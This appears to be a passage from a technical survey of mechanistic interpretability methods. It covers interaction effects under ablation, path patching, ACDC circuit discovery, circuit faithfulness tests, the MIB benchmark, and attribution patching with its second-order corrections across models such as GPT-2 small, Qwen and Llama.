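In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) measured interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The task was again to decide which of two people received an item, with five pairs of names. For each pair, Khemais searched 336 heads and 28 MLP layers for up to six components whose clean activations restored the right answer. Three of the five circuits found this way contained both a head and an MLP, and in each of those Khemais zeroed the first head and the first MLP that the search had found.

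The joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects in all three cases. As a share of the combined size of the single effects, the interaction was 6.6% for Sarah and Tom (only −0.117 logits), 12.4% for Mary and John, and 32.7% for Alice and Bob. Each figure is one measurement on one pair of prompts, so they are weak evidence about the average for the task. But Khemais had not chosen the components for their interactions, so the results are more informative about ordinary members of a circuit than results from a pair reported because it was extreme.

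Khemais also tested five small transformers trained to look up values in short lists. Eighteen of the ablations removed task-related directions from components in at least two layers. Khemais compared each result with a prediction that summed the removed parts' direct contributions to the answer, ignoring any response from later layers. The prediction missed by a median of 0.30 logits. This error combines the later layers' responses to each layer's ablation alone (median size 0.31 logits) with the interaction between ablations in different layers (median size 0.59 logits), so the two must often have partly cancelled.

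In one network, Khemais removed parts of two heads, one in layer 1 and one in layer 2. The responses to the separate ablations came to 3.85 logits, but a direct-effect calculation for the joint ablation was off by only 0.11, so the interaction must have cancelled nearly all of those responses. Such a calculation can therefore be accurate even when the effects of the single ablations are far from additive. Khemais also argues that no simple rule based on the sizes of the single effects should predict the sign of the interaction, because the sign depends on how the first change travels through the layers in between.

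### A nearly additive response in Qwen-2.5-7B

Erramilli found that pair terms did not detectably improve predictions of how strongly Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct leans towards refusing a request. The measure compared the log probabilities of four refusal openings with those of four compliant openings. The prompts included harmful requests and safe ones that superficially resembled them.

The components were eight directions in the residual stream, one at each of eight layers, that separate harmful from benign prompts. Instead of ablating them, Erramilli pushed the model's activations along different combinations of the directions, at two strengths. The final test used 128 new combinations at an intermediate strength, on 224 new prompts:

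| Model of the response | Parameters | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, corrected for strength | 20 | 0.003790 | 0.9829 |
| With all 28 pair terms | 48 | 0.003801 | 0.9835 |

The pair terms made the average error 0.29% worse. The 95% interval runs from 3.56% worse to 5.65% better, so it doesn't quite rule out an improvement above 5%, the threshold Erramilli had set in advance for practical importance. Erramilli treats the result as a reason to keep the simpler model, not as proof that the directions act independently.

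The interventions also seem to have been small. The reported errors and R² imply that the responses varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.036 in log-probability units, whereas the DNABERT-2 pair changed the loss by 2.04. The result therefore supports an additive model for small adjustments to refusal, but it isn't evidence about the effects of removing the same directions completely.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares the backup head L10H6 in GPT-2 small with a random head. After the Name Movers were removed, L10H6 wrote more strongly towards the right name, but the random head's direct contribution stayed near zero (+0.01). This is weak evidence about how often ordinary heads interact, because the comparison includes only one random head and did not test whether ablation effects add.

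### Finding task heads without interactions

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that the effects of the most important heads approximately add. They zeroed many random sets of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and fitted one effect per head, treating any interactions as noise. For mathematics problems in Llama 3.1 8B, 100 tests, each zeroing about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads, were enough.

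The method found important heads. Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing the five highest-ranked mathematics heads lowered accuracy on school-level problems by 23 to 61 percentage points, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 1.3 points or less. However, an additive model can find important heads even when their effects do not add, as long as removing each one hurts performance on average across the random sets. Some of the other results suggest that heads interacted.

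Bair and colleagues compared their method with two slower searches. The first removes every head once and takes the five with the largest single effects. The second, called greedy search, removes the most damaging head, tests all the others again without it, and repeats this until it has five. The table gives the fall in performance in Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, after removing the five heads that each method found:

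| Method | Model evaluations | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single effects | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Additive fit to random sets | 100 to 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

Greedy search did the most damage on all four tasks. Unlike the other methods, it tests heads after removing others, so it can find a head that matters only once another is gone. But retesting can also correct errors from small samples, since each test used only part of a dataset. So the advantage of greedy search is consistent with interactions but doesn't prove them.

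The researchers also removed the mathematics heads cumulatively, starting with the top one. Accuracy fell by 28.1 points with the first head, then by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points with the next four. If the list runs from the most to the least important head and the effects add, each drop should be no larger than the one before. But the drops grew from the second head onward, which could be due to interactions, errors in the ranking, or the use of accuracy as the output measure.

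Measuring damage by accuracy can even make a nonzero interaction unavoidable. The intact model solved 78.5% of the mathematics problems. Removing L1H29 lowered this by 77.3 points, and removing L1H31 lowered it by 77.2. The two drops add up to 154.5 points, but accuracy can fall by at most 78.5, so I must be −76.0 or lower. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads from their main results because they damage many tasks at once.

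They also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions between heads. Their additive method lowered mathematics accuracy by 41.1 points with 300 evaluations, while ProxySPEX lowered it by 41.9 points with 500. But they restricted ProxySPEX to 96 heads in three layers and gave it a tenth of the evaluations its developers had used. They also report that ProxySPEX reconstructs a model's output more accurately than an additive fit does. Leaving out interactions can be reasonable for finding a few important heads, but not for predicting the effect of removing an arbitrary combination of them.

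### Why the cases differ

The next table compares the cases that tested additivity directly.

| Model | Components | Intervention | Output measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | Two high-gain rows in one layer | Zeroed | Loss | Joint damage 72 times the sum |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Rows 161 and 749 in one layer | Zeroed | Loss | Joint damage 0.7% of the sum |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | A head and an MLP from a circuit, three cases | Zeroed | Logit difference | Interaction 7% to 33% of the single effects |
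| Qwen-2.5-7B | Eight directions, one per layer | Pushed by moderate amounts | Log probability of refusing or complying | No detected gain from pair terms |

The two most extreme results come from zeroing high-gain rows, which changes unusually large signals. This probably pushes later layers far outside their normal range, so part of each interaction may occur only because the model is broken. Weaker interventions can also have non-additive effects. In DNABERT-2, halving the rows instead of zeroing them made the interaction much smaller, but pair terms improved the predictions more than they did with zeroing.

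Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the most additive response and the much smaller DNABERT-2 gave one of the least additive. But the studies differ in every other column of the table, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size, task or output measure. Erramilli did not test the refusal directions under full ablation, and Tzanakakis and colleagues did not test the high-gain rows on a narrow task with a logit difference.

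The tests also differ in that the row experiments measured particular pairs directly, while the Qwen-2.5-7B experiment measured how much pair terms helped on average across many combinations. A large interaction can barely affect such an average if few combinations trigger it. For example, the Name Movers and their backups have an interaction of about one logit, but including it barely improved Erramilli's predictions for the IOI circuit.

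### What selection does to the estimate

Layer 7 of SmolLM2 has about 2.1 million pairs of rows, and Tzanakakis and colleagues tested three. They chose the three because two were catastrophic to lose and the third had an unusually high gain. All three pairs interacted, but a sample chosen this way can't show how many of the other two million do. Selection also exaggerates the typical size of interactions, since the DNABERT-2 pair was the strongest of 45. The researchers describe both cases as proof that such interactions exist, not as evidence that they are common.

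The choice of what to test can also hide interactions. Before these experiments, Tzanakakis and colleagues had tested one high-gain row in each of 22 models. Testing only one row per model cannot detect any interaction, and it would also have missed row 161. Bair and colleagues looked for capabilities that depend on a few heads, so their search could miss a capability spread across many redundant heads.

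Small samples can mislead even without deliberate selection. In the companion paper on the small transformers, Khemais compared the size of the interaction with how well an additive model predicted the ablated network. In the first 14 ablations, a clear gap separated the additive model's successes from its failures. The gap disappeared after 25 more ablations. Larger interactions still tended to go with worse predictions (rank correlation −0.83), but there was no longer a threshold below which the additive model could be trusted.

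How often effects fail to add also depends on whether one counts pairs or components. In yeast, only about 4% of gene pairs interact, but most genes belong to at least one interacting pair. The same could be true of a neural network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. If just 1% of those pairs interacted, scattered at random, about 76% of the heads would have at least one partner. The effects of most pairs would then add, but most single-head results would still depend on the presence of some other head.

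## Path patching and circuit search

Ablating a head affects every later component that depends on it, so the measured change can combine effects that reach the output by several routes. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another and holds the other routes fixed. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by hand, and later researchers automated the search by testing thousands of connections one at a time.

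### Patching one route at a time

Wang and colleagues choose a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or one of a later head's inputs. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those activations too.
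3. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its corrupted output and freezing every other head at its clean output. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one. Everything after the receiver responds normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact model.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route that passes through them. The MLPs still respond, so a "direct" path from one head to another includes routes through MLPs.

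For example, suppose A sends its output to B and C, B sends its output to C, and C produces the network's output. A outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt. In one version of the network, A outputs 2 on the clean prompt, B outputs −0.75 times A, and C adds A and B, so the direct route from A to C and the route through B oppose each other. In another version, A outputs 1 on the clean prompt, B copies it, and C outputs A + B, capped at 1, so the two routes are redundant.

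| Signal replaced with its corrupted value | Output, opposing routes | Drop | Output, redundant routes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From A to C only | −1.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| From A to B only | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (the same as patching A) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

When A's direct route to the output and its route through B have opposing effects, patching all of A gives a small drop of 0.5. Path patching separates this into a direct effect of 2.0 and an effect through B of −1.5. The Name Mover head L9H6 is a real example. Corrupting the whole head raises the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found a large drop when they patched only its path to the logits, because the later heads' outputs could not change in response.

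Path patching does worse than patching the whole component when the component's routes to the output are redundant. Patching either of A's routes alone has no effect, although A completely determines the output. The effect appears only when both routes are patched together, so their interaction is +1.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish two arrangements that can look the same when researchers patch whole components. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B boosts or cancels A's signal. Only the second arrangement has a direct path from A to the output.

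Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They found the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers first, then the S-Inhibition heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, and then the heads that supply the S-Inhibition heads' values. They found the Backup Name Movers by repeating the first step without the Name Movers.

### Testing many routes together

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They give each route its own copy of every component it passes through, so that changing one route leaves the others alone. A small network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and connections that skip them computes

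f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

With a separate copy of the input for each of its four routes, this becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, the researcher sets x₃ to the corrupted input and the other three to the clean one. A hypothesis about a circuit is then a list of the paths that matter, and the researcher gives all other paths the corrupted input. Researchers can't test every path separately in a real model, because even at a single token position, GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ routes through its heads, MLPs and skip connections.

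Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simple hypothesis that, in a two-layer model without MLPs, an induction head's keys depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, while its queries and values depend only on token embeddings. They scored each version of the hypothesis by how closely it reproduced the model's loss, where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. Restricting only the values to the proposed paths scored 64%, restricting only the queries scored 49%, and restricting only the keys scored 53%. Restricting all three scored 28%. When they revised the hypothesis, mainly by adding routes through other first-layer heads, the score for all three rose to 49%.

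The three separate shortfalls add up to 134%, while the joint shortfall was 72%. The score averages absolute changes in loss, so errors that cancel in the joint test still count in full in the separate tests. The gap is therefore not evidence of a sub-additive interaction.

### Comparison with genetic pathways

A gene knockout is like patching a whole component, because it removes everything the gene does at once. Geneticists use double mutants to infer which other genes a gene acts through. In the flowering example, a plant lacking both R and T looks like a plant lacking only T, so R must act through T. In a neural network, a researcher can replace only the signal from one component to another and measure the effect directly. The closest genetic equivalent would be a mutation that stops R's protein from acting on T but preserves its other functions.

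Path patching also measures the size of an effect, whereas the genetic test often gives only the order in which genes act. But a double mutant lets the geneticist measure one gene's effect when another is already mutated. A standard path-patching sweep tests each path with the others intact, so it cannot reveal a route that matters only when another has failed.

### Pruning one connection at a time

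Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for a circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge connects one node's output to another node's input, and GPT-2 small has about 33,000 of them. ACDC works backwards from the output:

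1. At each node, replace the signal on one incoming edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
3. If the increase is below a threshold, prune the edge, which means leaving it corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
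4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, one run of ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which other researchers had already found by hand. On the IOI task, one run kept nine heads, all from the published circuit. A run with a much lower threshold also kept the Negative Name Movers and several heads that the original study had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC never found the Negative Name Movers, because removing these heads raises the logit difference, which the search counts as an improvement.

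ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it visits edges, because pruned edges stay pruned. Suppose edges A and B feed an OR gate. If ACDC visits A first, it prunes A, because B still activates the gate. Removing B would now destroy the output, so ACDC keeps B. It therefore drops whichever edge it visits first. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer toy network with two heads.

Unlike single patches in the intact model, ACDC finds one member of the pair, because it tests B after pruning A and so measures D(B) + I(A,B) instead of D(B) alone. However, it measures each edge's interaction only with the edges it has already pruned, so the interactions it measures depend on the order in which it tests the edges.

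By default, ACDC visits later layers first and, within each layer, higher-numbered heads first. Six of the eight Backup Name Movers come before any Name Mover in this order. ACDC therefore tests their connections to the output while the Name Movers are still in place, which is when a backup is easiest to overlook. Starting with the Name Movers might keep more of the backups. In one experiment, on induction, Conmy and colleagues got better results by visiting lower-numbered heads first.

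The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so it does not limit the total damage. A hundred removals that each add 0.005 to the divergence increase it by 0.5 in total, slightly more than the 0.44 that Conmy and colleagues measured for the published IOI circuit.

The results of circuit search also depend on the output measure. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well it separated the edges of published circuits from all other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI it scored 0.87 with KL divergence but 0.59 with the logit difference. They caution that the published circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

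### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a finished circuit, each of which ablates many components together. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference after ablating everything outside C.

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still perform alike after losing the same components. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
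- **Minimality.** Every component v should matter in some situation. There should be a subset K for which removing v as well makes a large difference, so |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the tests with a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and combines them with an OR gate. C₁ alone is faithful but not complete, because removing C₁ from the circuit leaves nothing, while removing it from the model leaves C₂, which still does the task. The two circuits together pass all three tests, because each one is necessary for the task once the other is removed.

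The completeness test measures an interaction. If O is the set of components outside the circuit, the definitions of D and I give

F(M without K) − F(C without K) = D(O) + I(K,O)

D(O) is the faithfulness gap. If a circuit is perfectly faithful, any incompleteness equals the interaction between K and the components outside the circuit.

The 26-head IOI circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backups and Negative Name Movers has a gap of only 0.1, so it would look better if judged on faithfulness alone. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the model kept much more of its performance than the smaller circuit did.

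The full circuit isn't complete either. It has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built to make the score as bad as possible. The random subsets and whole groups gave small differences, but the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The subsets it found mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers did not work out why their effects were so large. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed performance by only about 1%.

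The faithfulness gap also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Conmy and colleagues ablated individual connections on prompts from one template, and their version of the IOI circuit scored 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, a gap of 0.87. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 118 heads outside the circuit and measured damage of 1.44, which is also a faithfulness gap. They point out that this gap includes every interaction among the omitted heads, so heads with negligible separate effects can still matter together.

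### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues tried to recover both members of an OR pair without testing combinations. They run a circuit search once with noising and once with denoising, keep the same number of edges each time, and compare the results:

- **AND edges** appear only in the noising circuit.
- **OR edges** appear only in the denoising circuit.
- **ADDER edges** appear in both.

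They applied this to three kinds of search: ACDC prunes edges one at a time, EdgePruning learns a mask over all edges at once, and EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients. As with single patches, noising misses inputs only at OR gates, where ACDC and EdgePruning find one input and EAP finds neither. Denoising misses inputs to AND gates in the same way, so combining the two directions recovers all three gates.

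In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues measured completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how badly the model then performed, which is a different test from that of Wang and colleagues. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times and counted the edges that appeared in one circuit of a pair but not in the other. On IOI, the combined search reduced the average count by:

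| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues report only these reductions, not the original counts, so the share of the variation that the combined search removes is unknown. They acknowledge that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than noising circuits and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

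On the IOI task, the gate labels partly fit the roles of the heads. OR edges into a head usually come from heads with the same role, such as several Induction heads that feed one S-Inhibition head. AND edges usually come from heads with different roles. Removing one OR edge into a component had little effect, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. But the labels don't show which edges back each other up. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three types, while the other two searches found far fewer OR edges, so the proportions partly reflect the search method.

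Interactions vary in strength, but a gate label records only whether an edge is on the noising list, the denoising list, or both. If the same rule is applied to single heads, a head's label can change with the size of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank L9H9 first by denoising and twelfth by noising, so it would be an OR component in a circuit of 10 heads and an ADDER in a circuit of 26. They rank the Induction head L5H5 second by noising and nineteenth by denoising, so it would change from AND to ADDER. The difference between a component's noising and denoising effects retains the information about strength that the labels omit.

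### What the benchmarks measure

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each circuit, the benchmark calculates

f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the logit difference after ablating everything. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots f against size. The area under the curve, called CPR, rewards methods that find components which help with the task. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, also counts components that hurt performance, and 0 is the best score.

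The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known IOI circuit. There it measures how well a method ranks the circuit's edges above the others (AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). These are some of the results from April 2025:

| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
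| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP with integrated gradients, which averages several gradient estimates for each edge, did best overall. Patching each edge separately measures exactly what the gradient methods approximate, but although it was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 small, it did badly elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples because the method is slow, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The second reason can't explain the gap on its own, because the gradient methods also score each edge separately. The learned mask considers many edges together, but it wasn't consistently better. These results therefore don't show whether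 accounting for interactions improves a search.

None of the three scores tests for backups. CPR and CMD ablate everything outside the circuit and leave the circuit intact. If either member of an OR pair is enough, a circuit with one member already scores 1, and adding the other uses up an edge without raising the score. A method could improve its AUROC by finding a backup only if the trained network contained one by design.

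Compiled networks are no better for this purpose, since most have essentially no interactions. Even in the 30 Tracr programs where Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions, the interaction was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

A method scored against the published IOI circuit gets credit for finding the eight listed backup heads, although not all of them act as backups. The completeness test would measure backup behaviour directly. A benchmark could remove the three Name Movers from both the model and the proposed circuit, then compare the resulting logit differences. If the circuit omits the heads that compensate, its logit difference should fall much more than the model's. For other tasks, researchers would first have to find out which components to remove.

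## Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which soon becomes impractical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when the language model Chinchilla 70B processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching uses the model's gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. Each estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one. Adding the estimates together also assumes that components do not interact.

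### The estimate

A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure changes when each activation changes slightly. If component A has activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the damage from noising it is approximately

D(A) ≈ (a − a′) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The calculation takes three passes through the model:

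1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every component's activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations again.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean output, which computes the gradients for all components together.

Attribution patching takes the same amount of computation for 144 heads as for millions of neurons. To score a connection instead of a single component, the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. A geneticist could try something similar by weakening each gene slightly, measuring the loss of fitness and scaling it up to predict the effect of a full deletion.

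### What the approximation leaves out

Let F(s, t) be the output after the researcher has applied a fraction s of component A's change and a fraction t of B's. The clean run is F(0, 0). A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

F(1, 1) = F(0, 0) + g_A + g_B + ½G_AA + ½G_BB + G_AB + higher-order terms

The g terms are first derivatives and the G terms are second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the g terms, which are the estimated damages with their signs reversed. It drops two kinds of second-order term:

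- **A component's own curvature.** ½G_AA corrects the estimate for patching A alone, when its effect per unit of change varies along the way.
- **The cross term.** G_AB measures how the effect of changing A depends on how far B has changed. If neither component reads the other's output, I(A,B) is approximately −G_AB.

Even exact estimates of the effect of patching each component alone would leave out the cross terms. GPT-2 small's attention heads have 144 own-curvature terms and 10,296 cross terms.

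*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) derives the cross term for two connections that enter the same component. It is the change in one signal, times the curvature of the later computation, times the change in the other signal. INT has the same form, but it averages the curvature over the whole range between the two prompts. The cross term uses the curvature at the clean run, so it is reliable only for small changes.

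Summing the estimates can also fail without any curvature, as in the earlier chain from A to B to the output, where every second derivative is zero. Attribution patching correctly estimates a damage of 1 for each component, and the joint damage is also 1. The estimates add up to 2 because the sum counts the same signal twice.

### Two toy networks

Two functions show what the gradients miss when components interact. In both, a and b are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

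The first is min(1, a + b), in which either input alone is enough to produce an output of 1. On the clean prompt a + b is 2, so small changes to either input leave the output at 1 and both gradients are zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that removing both inputs won't change the output, but the output falls from 1 to 0. Higher derivatives are also zero there, so including them doesn't correct the prediction.

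The second example is a × b, which is zero if either input is zero. When both inputs are 1, each gradient is 1, and removing either input lowers the output by 1. Adding the two effects predicts that removing both inputs lowers the output by 2, but it only falls from 1 to 0. Here the cross term corrects the prediction exactly.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. If both inputs fall together from 1 to 0, the gradient for min(1, a + b) is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half. For a × b, the gradient for each input equals the current value of the other, which falls steadily from 1 to 0. The average is 0.5 in both cases. The last row of the table adds a function with no interaction.

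| Output | D(A) and D(B), each | D(A and B) | I(A,B) | Joint damage predicted from clean gradients | Prediction with second-order terms | Average gradient for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The averaged scores add up to the correct joint damage in every row, but they are identical for a redundant pair, a pair that needs both members, and two independent components. They also don't show which components interact. In min(1, a + b) + min(1, c + d), all four inputs score 0.5, although a interacts only with b, and c only with d.

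Moving one input at a time while the other stays clean gives different averages, 0 for min(1, a + b) and 1 for a × b. These averages equal the exact single-patch effects, so this version removes the approximation error but still misses whatever patching one component at a time misses.

Both versions give a silent backup a score of zero, because its activation is the same on both prompts and the gradient is multiplied by the difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. No score that uses only this information can separate them, which helps explain why gradient methods do poorly at finding the IOI backups.

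### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attribution patching can also miss a component that has a large effect when patched alone. Researchers often rank components by their estimated effects and then patch only the highest-ranked ones exactly. This exposes false positives, but they never check a component that ranks too low. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these false negatives, and their method, AtP\*, combines a fix for each.

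The first cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and on the clean prompt the first token's score is 6 higher, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. If a patched key lowers the gap to −2, that weight falls by 0.88. The estimate from the gradient at the clean value is a fall of only 0.02, because the gradient there is very small.

To avoid this error, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use gradients only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it corrected the estimates for many queries and keys that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. But the correction applies only to the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. The method still treats later attention layers, MLPs and normalisation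 as linear, and changes one query or key at a time.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total effect is 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.99, an error of about 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, one-twentieth of the true value.

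To address this problem, Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one layer of a 24-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, and averaging over all 24 passes raises the final score to about 0.10. This is half the true effect but ten times the original estimate, so the component is more likely to be selected for an exact check.

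GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the extra computation. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because an accidental cancellation on one prompt often does not recur on another. Blocking a layer is equivalent to freezing its output, so GradDrop can raise a component's score when a later layer compensates for its loss, but it doesn't identify that layer as the backup.

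AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. This puts an upper limit on the single effects that the ranking may have missed, provided that effects approximately add. The check can easily miss a redundant pair, however. If each component enters a subset with probability p, patching one input to min(1, a + b) changes the output only when the subset also contains the other input. Its average effect is therefore p, which is close to zero for small subsets.

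### Integrated gradients for connections

Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) can give a connection a score near zero just because the gradient vanishes on the clean prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which runs the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted token embeddings and averages the gradients. Five blends were enough in their tests, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. Unlike plain EAP, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence from the intact model as the output measure. That divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so the gradient plain EAP relies on is zero there.

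They compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. On a task that involves naming the country a capital belongs to, EAP-IG's circuits recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance than EAP's at every circuit size.

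On the IOI task, circuits built from exact patching soon recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, measured by logit difference, while those built with the gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP-IG did not consistently estimate exact patching effects with less error than EAP. Its scores correlated better with the exact ones, but it ranked all the connections less accurately. However, it agreed with exact patching more often than EAP did on the top 50 or so connections.

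EAP-IG finds better circuits without estimating single patches more accurately, possibly because its scores include some of the interactions between components. Blending the prompts changes every component at once, as in the joint path for the toy functions, and a faithfulness test also corrupts most of the network at once. Hanna and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Correcting each component's own curvature

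A Hessian-vector product measures how the gradients change when activations move in a chosen direction. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, but computing the product takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require building the matrix. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use it to add the missing ½G_AA to each component's estimate. They also tried splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

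The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

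The correction worked well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama, but most of the error remained on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the patch was so large that the curvature at the clean run did not describe the whole change.

Most of the curvature arises in the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's own response had almost no correlation with the curvature of the output (r = 0.04), and correcting for the neuron alone made the estimates worse. They flag a score as unreliable when the correction is more than 0.3 times the original estimate. In GPT-2 small, the head L4H11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its correction was 1.32 times its original estimate, and applying it moved the head up to 12th.

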